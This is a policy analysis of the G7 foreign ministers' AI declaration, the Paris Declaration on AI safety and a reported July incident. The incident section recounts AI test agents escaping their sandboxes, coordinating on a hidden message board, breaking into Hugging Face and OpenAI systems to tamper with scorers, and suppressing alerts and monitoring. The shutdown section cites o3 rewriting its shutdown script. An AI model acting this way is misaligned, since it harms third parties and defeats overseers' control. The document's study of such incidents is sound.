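| Misuse | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological and radiological capabilities | The same fields as in May | Also crime, nuclear capabilities and explosives; states named as possible culprits |
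| Loss of control | Absent, though "design flaws" are mentioned | Named as a possible result of unintended behaviour | Absent from both press accounts |
| Innovation | A "pro-innovation approach" to risks | Benefits for productivity, public services, science and healthcare | Opportunities for science and the economy |
| Coordination | Talks on making risk assessments easier to compare | Sharing information on risks and incidents; a high-level group as an option | Further talks, including in the Hiroshima AI Process |

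The longer list of weapons may have come from Washington. In *America's AI Action Plan*, the White House wrote in July 2025 that the most powerful models might create new risks involving cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The foreign ministers' list is nearly identical, but police forces and armies elsewhere also group explosives with the other four, so the similarity does not prove that an American drafted it.

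The reference to states could just as easily have come from France, since Macron had warned of "authoritarian regimes" in June, as DPA reported. Foreign ministers would also be likely to mention states, because they spend much of their time on hostile governments.

The most important omission is loss of control. A paraphrase can leave things out, but this omission is fairly good evidence that the declaration doesn't address the risk. Akinai, the editor of Nihon Jiji Shimbun, had described the October statement in detail three weeks earlier, so his newspaper would probably have noticed if the foreign ministers had taken up the same risk.

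The United States may have objected to mentioning loss of control. France mentioned it in October, when it was writing in its own name, but it did not appear in May or, it seems, in November, when the United States had to agree to the text. However, nobody has reported such an objection, and the foreign ministers may simply have written about the kind of danger they know best.

The omission was a setback for Barrot either way. He had taken AI to the Security Council because models had broken into other companies' systems without being told to, but two months later he endorsed a passage about malicious actors on France's behalf.

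Officials can still raise the subject in the Hiroshima process. Under its code of conduct, developers should consider the risk that models might copy themselves, and work towards sharing incident reports. But the foreign ministers do not seem to have asked anyone to raise the subject, so whether it comes up will depend on which officials attend.

The October ideas on coordination had little more success. Neither press account mentions incident reports or the high-level group. Haberler reported that Barrot was still asking for new coordination after the meeting. Barrot would presumably have announced it if his colleagues had already agreed on how to coordinate.

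The ministers could have agreed on a modest step, such as a list of one office per government that can be reached at any hour if an AI model escapes. UN members have had a similar directory of contacts for cyber incidents since 2024. The list would need no treaty and no new rules for companies, so even a government that puts innovation first could have accepted it.

### What the United States accepted

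The United States gave up very little. It already wanted federal experts to check models for help with cyberattacks and weapons, so it could easily agree that these dangers exist. The Hiroshima AI Process was slightly harder for it to accept because the White House had complained in 2025 about vague codes of conduct, but American officials had already accepted praise for the process's reporting framework in May.

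Judging by the two accounts, Rubio did not get his "innovation-first" slogan into the declaration either. He had little need for it, because neither account reports any measure that would slow down American developers.

The drafters may have made a small compromise over vocabulary. Nihon Jiji Shimbun gives the heading as "Frontier models" and explains in brackets that this means the most advanced AI. That heading would have let the drafters avoid choosing between "artificial intelligence" and the new American name, "Super Intelligence", and it is more precise than either.

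In *G7 AI fight moves to who controls frontier model access*, Li (2026) argued in June that the dispute had moved beyond safety pledges to who can use the most powerful systems and whether governments can cut off that access. Neither account of the joint declaration mentions the question of access.

Both sides could still use the passage in the next dispute. An American official could argue that Washington has to control who gets frontier models because the allies agreed that they are dangerous in the wrong hands. A French official could answer that the ministers were worried about malicious actors rather than foreigners, so the passage does not justify denying access to a hospital in Lyon.

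The French official would have the better reading of the joint declaration, because the Commerce Department's June letter was based on nationality rather than intent. But the declaration is not legally binding, so winning this argument would not restore the hospital's access.

### Compared with Ukraine and Iran

The ministers wrote most of the joint declaration in the past tense, rather like the minutes of a meeting. Some of the verbs require governments to do something afterwards, while others describe something that the ministers had already finished doing when they left the room. In the FCDO's copy, the passages on Ukraine and Iran contain both kinds:

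- The ministers "decided to step up" financial and material support for Ukraine's energy supply, to help the country get through the winter. By spring, anyone will be able to check whether the support arrived.
- They "committed to continuing our coordination" to constrain Iran's ability to cause instability if diplomacy fails. They set no measures or dates, but they did say what the coordination is for.
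- They condemned North Korea, Iran and China for helping Russia's war effort, and "made clear" that they intended to keep taking action against these countries.
- They "discussed" increasing pressure on Russia's war economy, including through sanctions. This obliges nobody to impose any.

The AI passage is closest to the last of these. It promises only to continue discussions. The G7 could keep that promise by holding a single meeting, and nobody could say a year later that a government had broken it.

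The verbs are an imperfect guide, though. The ministers only "recognized" Britain's finding that Iran was involved in an incident at RAF Fairford, an air base in England, on 27 September, but in doing so the other governments publicly backed an accusation against a named state. Neither press account of the AI passage mentions a named state or a particular incident.

The language on Ukraine was not uniformly firm either. The ministers acknowledged that the country needs money for 2027 and beyond, but the paragraph gives no amount. They also took stock of air defence systems and other weapons, which they could do because the leaders had made specific pledges in Évian in June. On AI, the ministers had little to take stock of because the leaders had given them no task.

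Ministers naturally use stronger language about a war than about a new technology, so it is fairer to compare AI with the less urgent subjects. Nihon Jiji Shimbun describes more practical cooperation on several of them, including the ports network. The ministers welcomed the expansion of an alliance on critical minerals that began under Canada's presidency. They also backed a platform to coordinate their response to economic coercion, such as one country blocking another's exports to punish it for a political decision.

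The declaration gave AI less than any of these, although France had given it a separate working session. One reason may be that work on the others had started earlier. The minerals alliance was about a year old, while the foreign ministers had not mentioned AI in their November 2025 statement. The Hiroshima AI Process is older than the alliance, but neither account shows the ministers giving it any new work.

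### A security baseline or the lowest common denominator

The passage is arguably a shared security baseline, because all seven governments, including the United States, now agree in writing that hostile states could use frontier models against them. If North Korean hackers used one to rob a Japanese cryptocurrency exchange in 2027, for example, Japan would not first have to persuade the United States that this was a matter for foreign ministers.

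It also helps that the text is joint. The United States takes over the presidency in January, and ignoring a risk that Rubio had agreed to describe would be more awkward than ignoring a French chair's statement, which it could do without contradicting itself.

The case for calling the declaration the lowest common denominator is that almost no member had to change its position. In May, the members had already accepted the Hiroshima process and most of the warning about misuse, and the additions closely matched American policy. But the May text was modest too. CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026) reported that it came after months of negotiations and only acknowledged AI's effect on energy.

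The joint declaration describes the threat from AI but sets no rules, which falls well short of what at least one G7 foreign minister had wanted a few months earlier. *UK's Cooper warns of an AI 'Hiroshima' without rules* (Stan, 2026) reports that Yvette Cooper, then Britain's foreign secretary, thought AI could be the security threat of the decade. She called for global rules and warned against waiting for an "AI Hiroshima" before acting.

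G7 foreign ministers have written rules for technology before. In Lucca in April 2017, they adopted a separate declaration on how states should behave in cyberspace, which included the principle that a state should not knowingly let others use its territory for cyberattacks. Trump was already president, so his administration's dislike of international rules cannot fully explain the thin text in Paris. The ministers in Lucca could borrow principles that UN experts had agreed on in 2015, but the ministers in Paris had no such list for frontier AI.

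"Baseline" seems a fair word for what the declaration says about misuse, though the baseline is low. The word does not fit loss of control, because the G7 members do not appear to have agreed even on a description of the problem. Between 8 and 11 November, the G7 added no procedure for a government to warn its allies about an escaped model.

Governments that wanted to go further could sign the Paris Declaration, which Canada published as the "Paris call for AI safety and security". Canada and France are the only G7 members in the early list of signatories in Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*. In the version published as the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories begin with their "common responsibility" for building advanced AI that is safe, secure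 and widely available, whereas the foreign ministers had concentrated on keeping it from malicious actors.

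## The Paris Declaration on AI safety and security

On 9 November, the first day of the foreign ministers' talks, President Macron held a separate meeting on AI safety at the Élysée Palace. About 50 people took part, some by video. According to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), they included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Microsoft president Brad Smith and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

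The Paris Declaration came out of that meeting, and the G7 foreign ministers did not adopt it. Heads of state, heads of government and chief executives signed it. The declaration opens by crediting several earlier efforts, including September's Security Council meeting and the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, but does not mention the talks the foreign ministers were holding across the Seine.

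### How the text came about

The meeting may have started as a smaller event. On 6 November, Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) described it as a gathering of practitioners, researchers and people from industry called "Global Tech Thinkers".

Three days later, governments were signing a declaration. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), a report from the Spanish news agency EFE, reported eight countries at the meeting. If that is right, at least one of the nine governments on the final list did not attend. If EFE's eight included the United States, at least two signed without attending.

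The published versions do not name a drafter. French officials probably wrote at least the opening, because France hosted the meeting and had used an almost identical sentence about the global risks of frontier models in its October chair's statement.

Others seem to have added to it. The signatories state twice, in consecutive sentences, that they must protect society while encouraging research and innovation, perhaps because two delegations each wanted their own sentence and nobody had time to merge them. They also report what "today's discussions" had highlighted, so somebody presumably wrote most of the text before the discussions took place.

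The wording was still changing that day. In the version from the Prime Minister of Canada, the signatories agree that they urgently need results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Élysée version adds "verification" to the list. Verification would mean checking what a company or government reports, but the word does not appear in any of the three commitments.

### A common way to test models

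In the first commitment, policymakers, researchers and developers promise to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework should build on existing ones and include shared technical standards and testing tools that keep up with the models.

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. Testers might give a model a simulated company network and count how often it breaks in. In red-teaming, they act as attackers themselves and try to get past the model's safeguards.

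Developers' results are hard to compare because they depend heavily on how each developer runs the test. Suppose a model breaks into the simulated network in 5 per cent of its attempts. If the testers give it ten independent attempts and count any success, its expected score is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. One company could honestly report 5 per cent and its rival 40 per cent for equally dangerous models. A common standard would fix the number of attempts, the tools the model may use and whether its safeguards are on.

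The signatories want to focus on misuse, including cyberattacks and CBRN weapons, and on the risks of growing autonomy and misalignment, including loss of control. Misalignment is when a model's behaviour departs from what its developers intended. The foreign ministers' joint declaration, by contrast, does not mention loss of control, according to press accounts.

Loss of control is also harder to test for than hacking skills. A hacking test shows clearly whether a model got into the simulated network, but a model that behaves well in a test for loss of control may do so only because it has detected that it is being tested. The signatories will therefore probably agree on how to measure hacking skills long before they agree on how to measure obedience.

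They also agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared repository that anyone can read. The repository "could" include red-teaming protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress-test results. It would be most useful to countries that cannot test models themselves. Sierra Leone, for example, is a signatory, and its health ministry could look up how a model performed before using it in hospitals.

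The Paris Declaration does not define "non-sensitive" or specify who decides what qualifies. Some secrecy is necessary, because a complete test of whether a model can help somebody grow a pathogen would contain the correct answers. But a company could also withhold an embarrassing result by calling it sensitive. Publishing the scores and withholding the tasks would solve most of this problem, though a gang could still use the scores to choose which model to try first.

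The signatories set no date for the framework and named no organisation to run the repository. Stanciuc points out that they also agreed on no shared limits to risk. Two companies could run the same test, discover that their models can rob a bank, and publish the results in the same format. Both would have kept the promise even if one then withdrew its model and the other put its model on sale.

For the technical work, the signatories "recognize the role" of existing networks, in particular the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies that test AI. The United States was a founding member in 2024, so American evaluators could help develop the common methods even though their government did not sign the declaration.

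### Who answers for a model

The second commitment, on responsibility and accountability, opens with the strongest sentence in the declaration. All signatories commit to ensuring "strict compliance" with rigorous safety standards throughout a model's life, under the oversight of national authorities and with independent outside evaluation.

The standards are only those that "competent national authorities" have set or recognised, so where a country has none, companies have nothing to comply with. It is also unclear which country's authority is competent when a company trains a model in the United States and sells it in France. OpenAI could follow the American minimum standards due in January 2027 and believe it had complied, while a French regulator expected more.

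#### Independent evaluation and disclosure

The promise of independent evaluation is much weaker in the part addressed to developers of frontier models. They will support evaluation by qualified outsiders "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the same sentence adds "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements".

Some of this is reasonable. Synthesia, which makes videos with artificial presenters, should not have to pay biologists to test whether its software could help someone work with pathogens. Outside testers with deep access to a model can also leak its secrets. But the developer seems to decide what is appropriate, and the phrase "existing practices" could excuse it from doing anything new. A company that already gives an outside team a few days with each model could continue as before.

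Developers also commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. This commitment is not qualified by "where appropriate", but developers do not say when or to whom they will disclose this information. A company that tests less will know of fewer risks to disclose, so the disclosure commitment depends on developers also keeping their commitment to evaluate their models.

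#### Means of shutting a model down

Developers commit to "implement fail-safe mechanisms" that can shut down, restrict or pause a model, including during training and internal use.

This is one of the more useful promises because it covers AI agents that a company uses only to write its own code. Rules for products would miss such agents.

A working shutdown needs several things:

1. Somebody, or some program, has to notice that the model is misbehaving.
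2. A person on duty must have the authority to stop it, even if this ruins an expensive training run.
3. The mechanism has to stop every process the model has started and cancel its passwords and network access.
4. The model must have no way of interfering with the mechanism.

The last of these has already occurred in tests. In 2025 Palisade Research, an American non-profit, found that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes rewrote the script meant to switch it off. A safer design would keep the switch on a separate system that the model cannot access.

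The promise covers only operations "within their control". No developer could honestly promise more, but this limit leaves out the worst case, in which an agent has already copied itself to somebody else's computers. The mechanism can prevent a loss of control if it works early enough, but it is not much help afterwards.

#### Open-weight models

The same problem arises with open-weight models once others have downloaded them. The developers "acknowledge" that people can remove or get around a model's safeguards, and that it is important to address this while preserving the benefits of open development for research, innovation and safety.

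The signatories do not promise any particular measure, so a developer can keep releasing open-weight models as before. This matters for signatories such as Mistral, which publishes open-weight models, and Hugging Face, which runs the platform from which many people download them.

#### Liability

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test in California and disables a hospital in Rotterdam, and patients are harmed because their operations are delayed. The patients might seek compensation from the developer, the owner of the computers the agent used on the way, or the hospital. They would first have to find out which country's courts would hear the case and which law applied.

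The Paris Declaration recognizes "the need" for legal frameworks that clarify responsibility for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. It does not promise legislation or use the word "liability". Its two reasons for seeking clarity are to protect the people affected and to give AI companies legal certainty. These aims can conflict, since a low cap on compensation would give OpenAI certainty at the expense of the people harmed.

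The EU has gone further than most, but even it has gaps here. The European Commission gave up its proposed AI liability directive in February 2025. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. But it would probably not help the patients in Rotterdam, because the agent was still in testing and not yet on the market.

#### Governance inside companies

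Developers "recognize the importance" of continuous risk management, real-time monitoring for new capabilities, rigorous red-teaming by their own staff, and reporting lines that protect their researchers. They are also "committed to working on" a clear governance structure with adequate resources and independent oversight.

"Working on" is hard to break. A company with a half-finished plan for an oversight board is still working on it a year later.

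### Warnings and whistleblowers

The third commitment is to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems. The signatories call rapid alert systems "essential" for stopping problems from spreading and for responding together. They want these systems to build on existing arrangements, including those for cybersecurity.

An incident that became public the same day illustrates why. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* reports that France accused Iran of attacking the refrigeration networks of about 700 supermarkets and other shops in October. The attackers made the cooling units defrost, which spoiled food and caused fires. The report does not link the attack to AI, but a supermarket chain in Belgium with the same equipment could have disconnected it within the hour if the warning had reached the right person.

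Warnings about AI need more preparation than warnings about software flaws. Cybersecurity agencies have spent decades agreeing on how to describe flaws and rate their severity, but there is much less agreement on what counts as a serious "AI control incident", the declaration's term for a loss of control. The signatories therefore see value in agreeing on how to classify incidents. They also want to share "precursor signals", or signs that serious harm could follow. An agent's failed attempt to leave a test environment would probably qualify.

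Aviation is a good precedent for collecting such near misses. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system in which American pilots report mistakes that did not end in an accident, and NASA removes their names before sharing the lessons. Pilots report because they gain some protection from penalties. An AI company has no comparable reason to tell a rival or a foreign government that its model nearly escaped.

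The declaration covers warnings between companies and governments, between governments, and among companies. But the signatories only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be". They have not promised to create a mechanism, or even to explore whether one would help.

The wording is strange because, in the same text, they also call for "tangible and immediate results" in incident reporting. It is also weaker than Sam Altman's request at the Security Council in September for fast reporting and secure channels for warnings, but his company still signed the text.

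The promise to whistleblowers is much firmer. Policymakers "commit to offer" secure and confidential channels where employees and others can raise concerns about systemic risks without fear of legal or professional retaliation. Whistleblowers need "reasonable grounds" for their concerns, but the concerns don't have to prove correct. The channels cover only "systemic risks", so a complaint about a biased recruitment tool might not qualify.

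Such channels matter because a developer's staff may be the only people who know about a problem. An engineer might discover that her company left a bad test result out of its published report. She then needs someone outside the company to tell, and some assurance that she will not be fired or sued. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after journalists reported on it.

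The promise has less practical reach than it seems to. A 2019 EU directive already requires Finland, France and the Netherlands to provide reporting channels. Most of the engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic work in the United States, which did not sign. A French office could take a report from an engineer in San Francisco, but it could hardly stop her employer from dismissing her. She would probably do better to rely on a California law that protects some employees of frontier developers.

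### The signatories

The list of signatories changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's version has the earlier list, and the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the later one on 10 November.

| | List of 9 November | List of 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | The same six, with Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom |
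| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Synthesia, Sakana AI | The same companies without Sakana AI |
| Civil society | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri | None listed |

Neither version explains the differences. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, disappeared from the list when Japan's government appeared on it, possibly because of a clerical error. The civil society names may be missing because the Dutch ministry listed only governments and companies. The Canadian page describes the text as still open to new endorsements, so the list may have grown since 10 November.

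#### Governments

Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom are the four G7 countries on the list. The United Kingdom, which did not sign the Paris AI summit's statement in February 2025, brings the experience of its AI Security Institute.

Germany and Italy are not among the signatories, although the German company Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, and the Italian company Domyn are. Germany had joined the Call for Control in September, so its absence is weak evidence that it opposes international work on frontier AI.

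The United States took part in the meeting, represented by Bessent, but did not sign the Paris Declaration. The declaration leaves safety standards to national authorities and does not create a "new global governance structure" of the kind the United States objected to at the UN in September. That objection therefore does not readily explain why the United States did not sign.

The American absence matters more than any other for carrying out the declaration, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are American, and so are the authorities that could most easily inspect their computers or demand their records. The nine governments can set conditions for selling AI in their own markets, which gives them some leverage once a model is on sale. They have much less leverage before its release, a period the shutdown promise was also supposed to cover.

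China did not sign either. No Chinese company is on the list, so none of the developers' promises apply to the best open-weight models.

#### Companies

Of the three companies with the strongest public models, Anthropic and OpenAI signed and Google did not. Meta, Amazon and SpaceX are also missing.

The promises on shutdowns and disclosure are for "developers of frontier models", so the duties will fall mostly on a few of the nine companies that signed. The term clearly includes Anthropic and OpenAI, and Microsoft also develops large models. But Synthesia's AI generates videos and Black Forest Labs' generates images, so neither develops frontier AI in the usual sense of the most capable general-purpose models. Hugging Face mainly distributes other people's models. The signatures of these three companies still show support for the declaration.

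Google, Meta and SpaceX have not joined the Paris Declaration, but they are among the six companies that made safety promises to the White House. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies that have done both, and Amazon has done neither.

The French title, "Paris Call", recalls the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, which Macron launched in November 2018. That text was also non-binding and open to both governments and companies. About 50 countries supported it from the start, many more than the new one had at its launch. The United States joined three years later, under another president, so there is a precedent for late signatures.

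### Reactions

Macron wrote on X after the meeting that he had obtained commitments "from everyone" on independent and public evaluation, sharing alerts about serious incidents, and making developers take responsibility. This was an overstatement, because the United States took part but did not sign the declaration. He also overstated the commitment on alerts, where the signatories mostly recognise the value of doing better.

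CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, complained that the declaration has no means of enforcement, Stanciuc reports. In 2025, CeSIA had helped organise a campaign for international "red lines", things that no AI system should ever do and no developer should ever allow. The Paris Declaration contains no red lines, no deadlines, no body to check on the signatories and no penalty for a company that ignores its promises.

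Other campaigners wanted an international treaty to stop the AI race, and before the declaration came out, the group Pause IA had called a march in Paris for 14 November to demand one. *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris* (Boero, 2026) describes the planned route from the American embassy to the Chinese one. The route was well chosen, since neither country signed the Paris Declaration and even a perfect text among the nine governments would not have stopped the race between those two.

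Some researchers backed the text. The Canadian list includes LawZero, which is Yoshua Bengio's AI safety organisation, and SaferAI, a French group that assesses companies' safety practices. These supporters may still think the declaration is insufficient. In September, Bengio had asked the Security Council for the licensing of frontier AI, which the declaration does not include, but he could reasonably accept a promise of shutdown mechanisms in the meantime.

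Among the governments, Finland joined at the highest level, with its president, Alexander Stubb, taking part by video. His office had published the Call for Control. In *Finland's AI Safety Push*, Teige (2026) emphasises the particular obligation the declaration places on the people who build the models.

The best answer to CeSIA's complaint is that the signatories can enforce much of this through national law, and some already do. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the European Commission, and a California law requires large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. The words "where appropriate" in the Paris declaration do not exempt OpenAI from these duties.

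But this defence also makes the declaration look less important. A report to California's emergency services does not automatically reach the French government, let alone Sierra Leone's. The signatories were most cautious about sharing warnings across borders, where an international text could have added the most to existing law.

They could fix some of this without negotiating a new text. The nine governments could exchange emergency contacts, and France could offer to host the repository. Companies could start by publishing one set of results in a common format. These steps would not satisfy Pause IA, but they would at least give CeSIA something to check.

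## The Hugging Face break-in as a test of the texts

OpenAI and Hugging Face both signed the Paris Declaration. Four months earlier, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face's servers, although nobody at OpenAI had told them to. Both companies and a team of outside investigators have published detailed accounts, which makes the break-in a good test of what the texts would change.

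### What the agents did

In July OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises that measure how well a model can break into software. It had turned off some of the safeguards that its customers' models have, to see what the models could do at their best. Each agent was meant to work alone, without internet access.

The agents got around both restrictions, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, reached the internet, and on 11 and 12 July spread through Hugging Face's internal systems, where they obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. From 13 to 19 July they attacked OpenAI's own research network and gained full control of part of it. OpenAI's first statement, published on 21 July and later updated, adds that they got into four accounts on other companies' services.

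OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate the agents' behaviour. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the same title, about 1,200 agents in supposedly separate environments used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, while GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 per cent.

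The investigators looked for a motive in the reasoning the agents wrote before acting. The agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the exercises were scored, so they could trick or tamper with the scorer. Some were looking for solutions to particular exercises. Barrot was therefore only partly right when he wrote in October that the models had wanted to steal the answers.

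Most of the agents had already obtained the right answers by cheating. They had read online that the scorer would also check how they got the answers. OpenAI's own version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their results.

Hard exercises seem to have made the behaviour worse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the exercises that agents discussed on the board. Agents rarely gave up when they could not solve an exercise. A few refused to join in, including one that described what it saw on the board as "clearly infrastructure hacking".

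The investigation was independent but narrow. Three people spent six days at OpenAI, according to the opening of their report, which beSpacific (2026) reposted. They had about 1,300 agent transcripts and took no payment. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the extent of the security damage, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and its plans for fixing them. They also did not examine the attack on OpenAI's own network after 13 July, so the public account of that week comes from OpenAI alone.

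### OpenAI's response and California's lawsuit

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. It locked away the internal model and paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) on the models it planned to release. In late August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Automated monitors must now check the reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in such training or in tests. If a monitor raises the most serious kind of alert, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

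California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November, a week after the company signed the Paris Declaration. AP's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta calls OpenAI a "public nuisance", a legal term for something that harms or endangers the public. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. AFP's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes the allegation that OpenAI tested its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public".

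OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The problem is common, and The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving, across all the major AI companies. But *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports Bonta's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", and OpenAI's defence is an awkward answer to that claim, because the more often agents had escaped elsewhere, the easier it was to foresee that OpenAI's might.

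### Who would have had to report it

The table shows what each of the four texts would have required if all of them had existed in May 2026, when OpenAI's agents first started leaving each other messages. The entries for the joint declaration and the White House Accord are based on press accounts.

| | Reporting: to whom and how fast | Who could stop the run | Who answers for the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
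| Joint declaration | No duty | Not covered | Not covered |
| Chair's statement, October | Governments share information on incidents; no deadline | Developers "could" take precautions before release | Not covered |
| Paris Declaration | Companies and governments see value in "timely" sharing; no named recipient | The developer, which promises a means of shutdown | Governments recognise that the law should be clearer |
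| White House Accord | Checks by internal teams, auditors and the board; no outside recipient mentioned | The developer | Not covered |

None of the four texts would have required OpenAI to tell a government anything by a fixed date. A deadline would not have helped much, though, because OpenAI's security team informed Hugging Face and the public on 21 July, two days after receiving an alert and one day after linking the activity to Hugging Face.

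Existing rules allow more time than that. California's 2025 law on frontier AI gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. It is unclear whether either applied. The California law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, although its category for models that deceive their developers might have fitted better. The EU code may not have applied because the model behind most of the attack was never on the European market.

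OpenAI reported quickly once it knew, but it found out late. By 19 July Hugging Face had discovered the intruders itself, removed them and published *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its account of the break-in. A warning would have been most useful in late May, when a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the message board and some unauthorised internet access. Axios reports in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs.

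Of the four texts, only the Paris Declaration clearly covers this stage, because its signatories also want to share early signs of serious harm. If OpenAI had told Anthropic in May, Anthropic could have checked its own tests, from which Claude models also escaped. Hugging Face would have gained less, because nobody knew in May that it would be the target.

But the May observation did not reach the right people inside OpenAI. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage on an internal system. Security staff fixed the weaknesses they knew about, and the tests resumed. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board, so a duty to report it to the French government would probably have failed at the first step.

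The texts also neglect the victims. Hugging Face is an AI company, so the Paris Declaration's wording on warnings among AI companies covers it. If the agents had broken into a water company, OpenAI could have followed the Declaration's wording by telling only a government, and the water company would have depended on that government to pass the warning on.

### Who could have stopped the run

Only OpenAI could have stopped the agents at their source. Hugging Face removed them from its own systems, but they went on to attack OpenAI's network for another week. American officials would not have seen the main model under the voluntary testing framework from June, because the framework gives them access to models before release and OpenAI never planned to release this one.

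The developers' promise in the Paris Declaration to have a means of shutting models down applies to this case, since it covers training and internal use. But OpenAI apparently had such a means already, because it began stopping the runs on the day of the alert. Its monitoring did not cover these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because the company improved the system with hindsight, but even a few hours' warning would have helped.

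The developers' firm promise covers what OpenAI already had. Their statement on monitoring comes closest to what OpenAI was missing, but it only "recognize[s] the importance" of monitoring, by which they mean watching for new capabilities rather than for misbehaviour.

The tests stopped during the outage in early July, and OpenAI restarted them. Somebody needed the authority to refuse the restart and enough information to know that they should. OpenAI has since set clearer rules on who can approve a restart. Such rules might have prevented the break-in, but none of the four texts seems to mention them.

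The White House Accord could have been surprisingly useful here, because the failure in July was largely one of self-policing. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms more critically: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." An auditor who asked for a list of every place where OpenAI ran agents, and checked which had monitors, could have found the gap without understanding how the models worked.

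However, if the minimum standards due in January cover only products on sale, an auditor could approve a company with the same gap. Board oversight would probably have added little, because OpenAI's board already had a safety and security committee in July. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to turn the Accord into binding regulation. Binding rules would matter most for a company that preferred not to look for problems.

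According to Boone, OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and turn off monitoring. A monitor therefore has to run somewhere the agents cannot reach.

### Who would answer for the damage

The damage to Hugging Face was modest. The company had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists, but it found no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models its users download.

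The Paris Declaration would not have helped Hugging Face recover its costs, because the governments recognise a need for clearer law only where damage is "large-scale", and rebuilding a few servers is unlikely to qualify. *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, in The Record, predicted that the incident would raise questions about liability, but Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, was conciliatory. OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to its programme for vetted cyber defenders.

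Judging by the reported demands, California's lawsuit would not compensate Hugging Face either, but it may give the Paris Declaration some force. Bonta argues that OpenAI's earlier promises about safety deceived the public. If a court accepts that argument, a company that breaks a promise it signed in Paris could face a similar claim in California, even though the Declaration has no penalties of its own.

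This only works if the promise is specific enough for a judge to tell whether a company broke it. A judge can decide whether the company had a working way to shut down its models, but would struggle to decide whether it had sufficiently recognised the importance of monitoring.

### A break-in without malicious actors

According to press accounts, the foreign ministers warned in the joint declaration that malicious state and non-state actors could misuse frontier models. No state or criminal gang was behind the July break-in. Delangue said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. Fortune (2026) reports that an engineer who worked on Hugging Face's technical report said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

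It is much more natural to read the ministers' passage on malicious non-state actors as being about people than about the agents themselves. The ministers wrote about actors who misuse models, and if the agents were those actors, the model would have to misuse itself. One could make a strained case for the other reading, because some of the agents recognised that they were probably doing something unauthorised and carried on.

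The wording also causes a practical problem, because a victim often can't tell at first whether anyone is behind an attack. On 16 July Hugging Face knew that an AI system had carried out the break-in, but not which model it was or who was running it. It reported the break-in to law enforcement as a crime. The case looked like the misuse that the ministers later described until 21 July, when OpenAI explained what had happened. The explanation didn't change the repairs that Hugging Face had to make to its servers.

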